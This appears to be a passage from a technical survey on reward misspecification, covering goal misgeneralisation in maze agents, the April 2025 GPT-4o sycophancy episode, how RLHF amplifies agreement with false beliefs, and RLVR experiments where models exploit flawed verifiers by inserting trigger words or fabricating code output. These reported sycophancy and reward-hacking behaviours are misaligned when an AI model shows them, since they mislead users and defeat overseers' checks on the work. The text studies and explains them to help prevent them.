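Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one that had been trained with the cheese always in a 5 × 5 area at the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two forked, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple classifier given three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The outcomes were therefore not random, and the network was more likely to go to cheese that was close by.

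Halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In 11 of them, the active positions tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels mattered by replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore mainly carried the cheese's position but also had some other influence.

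The researchers could often send the network to a place they chose by setting just one activation out of 32,768 to a large value. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but neither worked as well as moving the actual cheese, which means other parts of the network also tracked its location.

Steering revealed a second goal in the same layer. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner, and adding it made the network more likely to go there. But adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking,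 so the vectors do not control the two goals in both directions. Still, the edits show that the network had learned both the intended goal and the unintended one, and that the situation determined which one it followed.

### Correct rewards that do not teach the hidden state

An agent can also fail because it never learns to represent what the goal depends on. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with hidden automata, machines that move between a few states as they receive symbols. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns a reward only if the final count is even. The agent picks the symbol on about half the steps, and the other symbols are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, so it has to track the state itself.

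Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate and probe the network for the true state. A recurrent network (one with memory) learned to identify the state perfectly when trained on it directly. When trained with reward alone and a weak method, the same kind of network scored 66% of the best possible rate on parity, about the same as random play, and the probe did no better than guessing. A stronger method, PPO, raised the score to about 80%, but the probe recovered the state only partly.

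One explanation is that later chance events hide the effect of early actions. In the parity task, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent's later choices don't depend on what has happened, the average learning signal for an action is at most proportional to 0.5ˢ, where s is the number of steps that follow. For ten steps, 0.5ˢ is about a thousandth. This limit need not hold for an agent that reacts to later symbols, so Allchin offers the explanation only as a candidate.

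Parity belongs to a class called permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two states to the same state, so an agent cannot recover the state from the last few symbols and has to track the whole sequence. Allchin trained agents on 153 new random automata, and the probe failed to recover the state adequately in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others.

Few of these agents had found a successful shortcut like the one in CoinRun. Their median score was 48% of the best possible, and only 2 of the 106 failures had a score of at least 85%. By contrast, on a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the state was easy to decode but the agent scored only 41%. On a similar task, Allchin edited the activations along the decoded direction in five trained agents. In three, the edit changed the action as predicted more often than a random edit did, but in the other two it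 did no better than chance.

More informative observations made the state easier to learn. For a counter with five states, Allchin added a symbol that revealed the state on 10% of steps and was noise on the rest. The probe's advantage over always guessing the most common state rose from 14 to 38 percentage points, and to 47 when the network also had to predict the extra symbol.

### Training on the levels that matter

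Designers could fix goal misgeneralisation by including levels where the goals come apart, as the randomly placed coins did, but they may not know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use an adversary to look for them. Regret on a level θ is the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own:

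G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the intended goal and a wrong one differ on 1% of levels, and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. An agent that follows the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with that agent. The alternative is to have an adversary pick the levels that maximise the agent's regret, the reward it loses relative to the best policy, and train the agent to minimise that regret. The adversary would choose the 1% of levels where the agent fails. Because an ideal policy has zero regret on every level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues can prove that a policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum loses at most 0.02 on average under any mix of levels.

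They tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of training levels that separated the goals. To learn the intended goal, ordinary training on random levels needed a share of about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal with a share of 1%. The best method, which edited existing levels to make new ones and calculated each level's best possible reward exactly, learned it at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%.

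Exact calculation is rarely possible outside such small worlds. In a task where agents collect keys to open chests, an adversary that edited levels and estimated the best reward from past attempts did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely got a high reward by chance on the important levels, so the estimates for those levels were too low and the adversary overlooked them. If no training level separates the goals, the adversary also needs a way to create one.

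Another approach is to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They had each agent choose between two objects at a time, many of them new. For about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, agents learned less about the second target's new feature.

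Brown and Young also developed a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. Using it elsewhere may require refitting it, because different features dominate in different set-ups. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

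A readable policy can reveal some of these faults before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a small decision tree in a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree's rules solved that layout, but reading them showed that they did not amount to seeking the goal. Large networks can't be read as a list of rules like this, so it matters more for them to search for levels that expose such faults.

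That search depends on the reward being correct on rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward on those levels. If it is wrong, an adversary searching for high regret could concentrate training on levels where the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

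## GPT-4o and the preference for agreeable answers

Chatbot developers derive much of their models' reward from human ratings, whereas CoinRun's designers wrote its reward by hand. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offers in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

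OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update changed how training used feedback, memory (stored information about a user) and recent data, and it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive response. But the A/B test measured approval from the same kind of people whose ratings were used in the reward, so it was likely to share the reward's errors.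 ImageNet's validation labels similarly shared errors with its training labels.

OpenAI could directly observe its additions to training, its test results and the released model's behavior, but it had to infer the cause. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said only that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect.

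The inferred cause is arithmetically plausible. Suppose that correcting a false belief scores 1 point higher than agreeing with it on the main reward, but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the correction's combined score is higher by (1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w, so agreement scores higher once w exceeds a third. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

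OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems of behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. Its first statement also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### From comparisons to a trained model

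A thumbs rating judges one answer, but most research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons. A rater reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a score r and that

P(rater picks y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which depends only on the difference between the score of the answer the rater chose, y⁺, and the score of the one the rater rejected, y⁻.

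Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed since this stage of training began, and large if the policy often gives answers that were rare before. The penalty discourages large departures from the base model, and β sets how much weight reward gets relative to the penalty.

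### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this procedure makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, the ideal solution is

π_β(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z, where Z = E[e^(βr)].

Here and below, E averages over the base model's answers. Let A(y) be 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model's rate of agreement is E[A·e^(βr)]/Z, and subtracting the base rate E[A] gives

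change in agreement = (E[A·e^(βr)] − E[A]·E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

For small β, e^(βr) is about 1 + βr, so the change is approximately β × Cov(A, r). If the base model agrees with probability p, this equals

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers).

Light training therefore increases agreement whenever the base model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its corrections. The effect is small if the base model almost always agrees or almost never does.

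Suppose a user believes that unused muscle turns into fat, and the base model has three possible replies.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 40% | 47% | 16% |
| Corrects the user bluntly | 0 | 50% | 21% | 1% |
| Corrects the user and explains why | 2 | 10% | 32% | 83% |

Raters in this example sensibly prefer the explained correction to agreement, picking it 73% of the time. Light training still increases agreement, because most of the base model's corrections are blunt. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.33 for corrections, so the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.16. Heavier training favours the best reply, the explained correction, so agreement falls. The reverse can also happen if corrections score better on average but a few flattering answers score highly enough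 to dominate under heavy training.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in average reward back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this difference equals the average log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. The average log-odds can favor one kind of answer while the win rate favors the other. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers win 63% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.16, so light training would make agreement less frequent.

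To see how often public reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of several thousand prompts and scored them with these models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

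The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging tone or to length. One of the prompts also asked for the model's favourite colour, and a user is unlikely to hold a false belief about that.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. The penalty is

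λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)).

In the muscle example with β = 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 2.06, so λ is about 0.28. The penalty returns agreement to 40%, and the other 60% splits between blunt and explained corrections in the same ratio as without the penalty. With β = 3, λ is zero because training already reduces agreement. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, the penalized policy has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would produce without the penalty.

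The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse, but a base model that agrees with 40% of false beliefs will still do so after training. The penalty also requires a detector that recognises endorsement, including endorsement by selective framing, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their formula in training, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

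### Evidence that raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that raters prefer agreeable answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference data by 23 features, then used these descriptions to predict which answers raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

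Researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is partly due to better writing, because the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts and people had written the brief corrections by hand.

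During reinforcement learning against this reward model, the language model gave increasingly biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training probably contributed too.

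The study of HH-RLHF did not separate sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two for three datasets and measured how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
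|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena's users, however, strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are then likely to share the mistaken belief. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt.

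A preference for agreeable answers can also come from scoring instructions written by an AI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write instructions for a language model that served as the judge in training. When asked to reward supportiveness, Claude wrote criteria that favoured answers which "validate their views". The researchers picked 20 values likely to have this effect and trained copies of a small Llama model to score well on each value or on its opposite. Copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. When the researchers used 20 randomly chosen values instead, training towards the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training towards its opposite in some cases and less in others.

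A larger increase came after training, when the researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 points. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory, though the users were synthetic.

### Raters who contradict themselves

People's ratings also vary from one occasion to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts and answers scored by the same person. The typical rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in the PluriHarms dataset.

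As with wrong labels, random inconsistency does less harm than a shared preference for agreement. Suppose careful raters would choose a correction over an agreeing answer 60% of the time. If a fifth of all choices are coin flips, the correction still wins 58% of the time, and a reward model trained on enough data will learn to rank it higher. If that fifth always goes to the agreeing answer instead, the correction wins only 48% of the time, and more data will make the reward model more likely to rank the agreeing answer higher.

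This kind of bias can have sources other than the raters' beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove the shift. They have not yet tested this.

### Over-optimisation

Even if raters have no bias, a reward model learns their preferences imperfectly, and training can exploit its errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The previous section described when this can happen in principle. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

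They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and optimised language models against imperfect proxies for it. As training moved a model away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(a − b·log d), where d = √KL.

R is the change in gold score since the start of training, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of its training data. With a = 2 and b = 1, the score peaks at d ≈ 2.7, returns to its starting value at d ≈ 7.4, and falls below it with further training.

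Larger language models started with higher scores and gained less from training, but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably raise the gold score, so in these experiments it offered no clear advantage over stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

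These curves capture the reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer, but not errors in the raters' own judgment. If raters prefer unwarranted agreement, an accurate gold score includes that preference and can keep rising as the model becomes more sycophantic. Watching for a fall in the curve would therefore not reveal a problem like GPT-4o's, where users in the A/B test liked the model.

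### Learning the wording or the meaning

The same comparisons can also teach a reward model different things, depending on its design. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs built from the same language model and trained with the same data and loss. An explicit reward model computes r = u·h(x, y), a weighted sum of the activations h at the end of the answer. An implicit one uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer's words:

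r = c × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the model before training and c is a constant.

The researchers trained both designs to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers and used new prompts, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only 1.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to score agreement in unfamiliar words below disagreement.

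The updates explain why. If the activations stay fixed, one training step on a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ changes the explicit reward of a new answer ȳ in proportion to

h(ȳ)·(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)).

An answer gains reward if its activations resemble those of the chosen answer, whatever its wording. The implicit reward depends on word probabilities, which must sum to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely in the same position, even though the two mean the same thing.

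The prediction still held in the experiments, where the activations could also change. On ordinary chat data, implicit models also did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but they matched or outperformed them when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

Better generalisation can also spread sycophancy. If raters favour agreement in the answers they see, an explicit reward model is more likely to reward agreement phrased in ways that no rater has judged.

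### Sycophancy in the activations

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers look for sycophancy in open models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used simple questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. They used differences in average activations to compute directions for agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise.

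In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), while praise had a separate direction throughout. Steering along the direction for agreement with false claims changed how often the model agreed with them by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0 point on average. The model therefore encodes the difference between warranted and unwarranted agreement. Agreeing with a false claim also means stating something false, so the direction may partly represent falsehood, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave its relation to honesty open.

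Steering is less selective if the researcher builds the direction from agreement in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed a direction in layer 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by subtracting the average activations for agreement from those for disagreement. Adding this direction cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with two opposite opinions, such as whether cats or dogs are better. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions of the activations, but the direction overlapped equally with both. An evaluation that tested only false statements would have missed the side effect.

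The effect of steering also depends on which part of the model researchers steer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the main activations of layer 15 identified these cases with 99.6% accuracy. Steering the main activations raised accuracy after the user's challenge from 43% to only 47%, while instructing the model to stay truthful raised it to 48%. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers raised it to 54%. These heads responded strongly to the user's words of doubt. With this steering, Gemma still abandoned 34% of its correct answers, down from 41%.

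Results also vary between models and methods. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no direction that controls whether a model gives in to pushback. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions extracted for various personas, without sycophancy in mind, reduced sycophancy about as well as directions made for that purpose. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on human ratings to find out which of these directions, if any, the training strengthened. They could then see whether the training creates a direction for agreement or makes the answers depend more on one that pretraining had already produced.

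## Arithmetic training with a checker that has a planted flaw

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's scores as the reward instead of human ratings. People write the answer keys, tests and matching rules that the verifier uses, so mistakes in them become errors in the reward.

### Answer keys and matching rules

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how one model's developers set up their verifiers. For school maths problems, a program extracted the last number in the model's answer and compared it with an answer key. For instructions with a checkable constraint, the developers used a separate checking function for each type of constraint.

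Matching answers takes more than comparing text, because "1/2" and "0.5" should both count as correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote thousands of correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Four common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One of them also accepted wrong answers because it tolerated a relative error of 0.01%. When the right answer was 10,000 or more, it passed every answer that was off by one.

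Models don't produce such rewrites at equal rates, so these figures are not error rates in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on model-written answers. Over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems.

Language models used as verifiers often err in the other direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The next section covers possible errors in the answer key itself.

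### One group of four answers

Much of this research uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with each other. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct.

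| Verifier's marks | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All marks right | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Second answer wrongly accepted | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| First answer wrongly rejected | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every answer accepted | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the checker accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), training reinforces that answer as strongly as the correct one. If it rejects the correct answer (a false negative) or accepts every answer, this group provides no learning signal.

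### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and n the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors are random, every correct answer has an expected reward of 1 − n and every wrong answer has an expected reward of f. The difference is

J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n.

Subtracting the group's average leaves this difference unchanged. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation σ then gives an average gap in advantage of about J/σ between correct and wrong answers. With a perfect verifier, J is 1.

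Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to predict how training proceeds. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, there is no systematic change, and below zero wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends.

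The slowdown depends on how good the model already is. With f = 0.2 and n = 0.3, J is 0.5, and learning runs at about half the normal speed when the model is right half the time. It runs at less than a third of the normal speed when the model is right 90% of the time, because σ no longer shrinks as the answers improve.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping unit test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

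| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results support the prediction about direction. They can't confirm that noisy and clean training end in the same place, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the scores still differed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the gap persisted on school maths problems despite much more computation, but that computation went into sampling more answers per question rather than into longer training. Rad and colleagues also show that with a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, training settles at a level that depends on J.

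The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. When the model is 13% accurate, J/σ is about 1.5 for a verifier whose only error is rejecting correct answers, because it gives few rewards. It is about 0.7 for one whose only error is accepting wrong answers, because it rewards most of the group. Small groups narrow the difference, because many then contain no rewards. The order reverses for a model that is usually right, which may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful than false positives.

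### Planted errors in decimal sums

The derivation of J assumes that a model can't influence the verifier's errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps, each using 64 new questions with four answers per question. Because a program can check these sums exactly, they could plant an error in the verifier and still measure true accuracy throughout.

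| Planted error | Qwen, sums right | OLMo, sums right |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
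| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the first pattern a delay, in which accuracy lags behind that of a model trained with an exact verifier but ends at a similar level. Random errors usually had this effect, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind with a verifier that rejected half of the model's correct answers.

Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers with the formula marker, correct answers without it earned more reward, so the model stopped using the marker and the verifier made no further errors. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at the sums.

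A plateau occurs when accuracy rises but stops well short of the normal level. The sum above equals 79.637, so a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. Within about 50 steps, such verifiers accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave. All four answers in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stalled.

Some of the improvement before a plateau may come from less varied answers rather than better arithmetic. Untrained Qwen got 20.6% of sums right at the sampling setting used in training, but 53.3% when the researchers made its sampling less random. A similar reduction in randomness during training could therefore account for much of the rise to 64% or 69%.

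### Why "Certainly" and "python" end differently

In a collapse, true accuracy eventually falls, and here it fell almost to zero. The rules for "Certainly" and "python" are equally crude, and a model could satisfy either by adding one word to a normal answer. With "Certainly", the models did roughly this, opening with the word and then working through the sum as usual. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a Python program. They had no way to run the code, so they made up its output, which in one example was about −33.05 for the sum above.

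The word "python" was part of a way of answering that the models had picked up in pretraining, and rewarding the word reinforced all of it. Egashira and colleagues measure whether such a habit helps or hurts with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average advantage, under an exact verifier, of the answers that contain t.

In the group of four with one correct answer, a phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58. A phrase that appears only in a wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

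They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
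| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the trained model repeated over and over instead of answering.

"Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was rarer, and it disappeared during training. If answers are independent, a group of four contains at least one answer with "reason step by" about 42% of the time, but one with "let me verify" only 22% of the time. Correct answers without "let me verify" therefore had more chance to become common before that phrase did.

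The result also depends on the starting model. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word, and it learned normally.

These experiments measured only outputs, so they can't establish what happened to the features that the models use for arithmetic, but results over repeated attempts give some indication. After training with "Certainly", which led to the plateau, Qwen solved 90.0% of sums at least once in 16 tries, almost the same as after clean training (91.0%). After training with "python", which led to the collapse, the figure was only 4.0% for Qwen and 21.2% for OLMo.

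### Why the error rate doesn't predict the outcome

Suppose 10 of a model's first 100 answers use code and are all wrong. The other 90 use ordinary prose, and 20 of them are right. A verifier that accepts anything with "python" passes 10 of the 80 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 12.5%. It rejects no correct answers, so J is 0.875. If the verifier's errors were random, the model would learn almost normally.

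Every code answer earns 1, while prose earns an average of 0.22, so training can raise the reward quickly by shifting answers to code. As code spreads, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero. J never becomes negative, because this verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the formula of Rad and colleagues does not predict a collapse. The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely to earn a reward, but here that likelihood depends on how the answer is written.

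Egashira and colleagues showed the same problem with the tolerance for near misses. They halved the accepted range so that the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. This verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors push the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

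Conditional advantage predicts more than the error rate does, but to calculate it, someone has to suspect the trigger and correctly check a sample of answers. Another option is to use an exact verifier occasionally. Using one at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing collapse with "python" required using one at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

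### The case that an imperfect verifier is good enough

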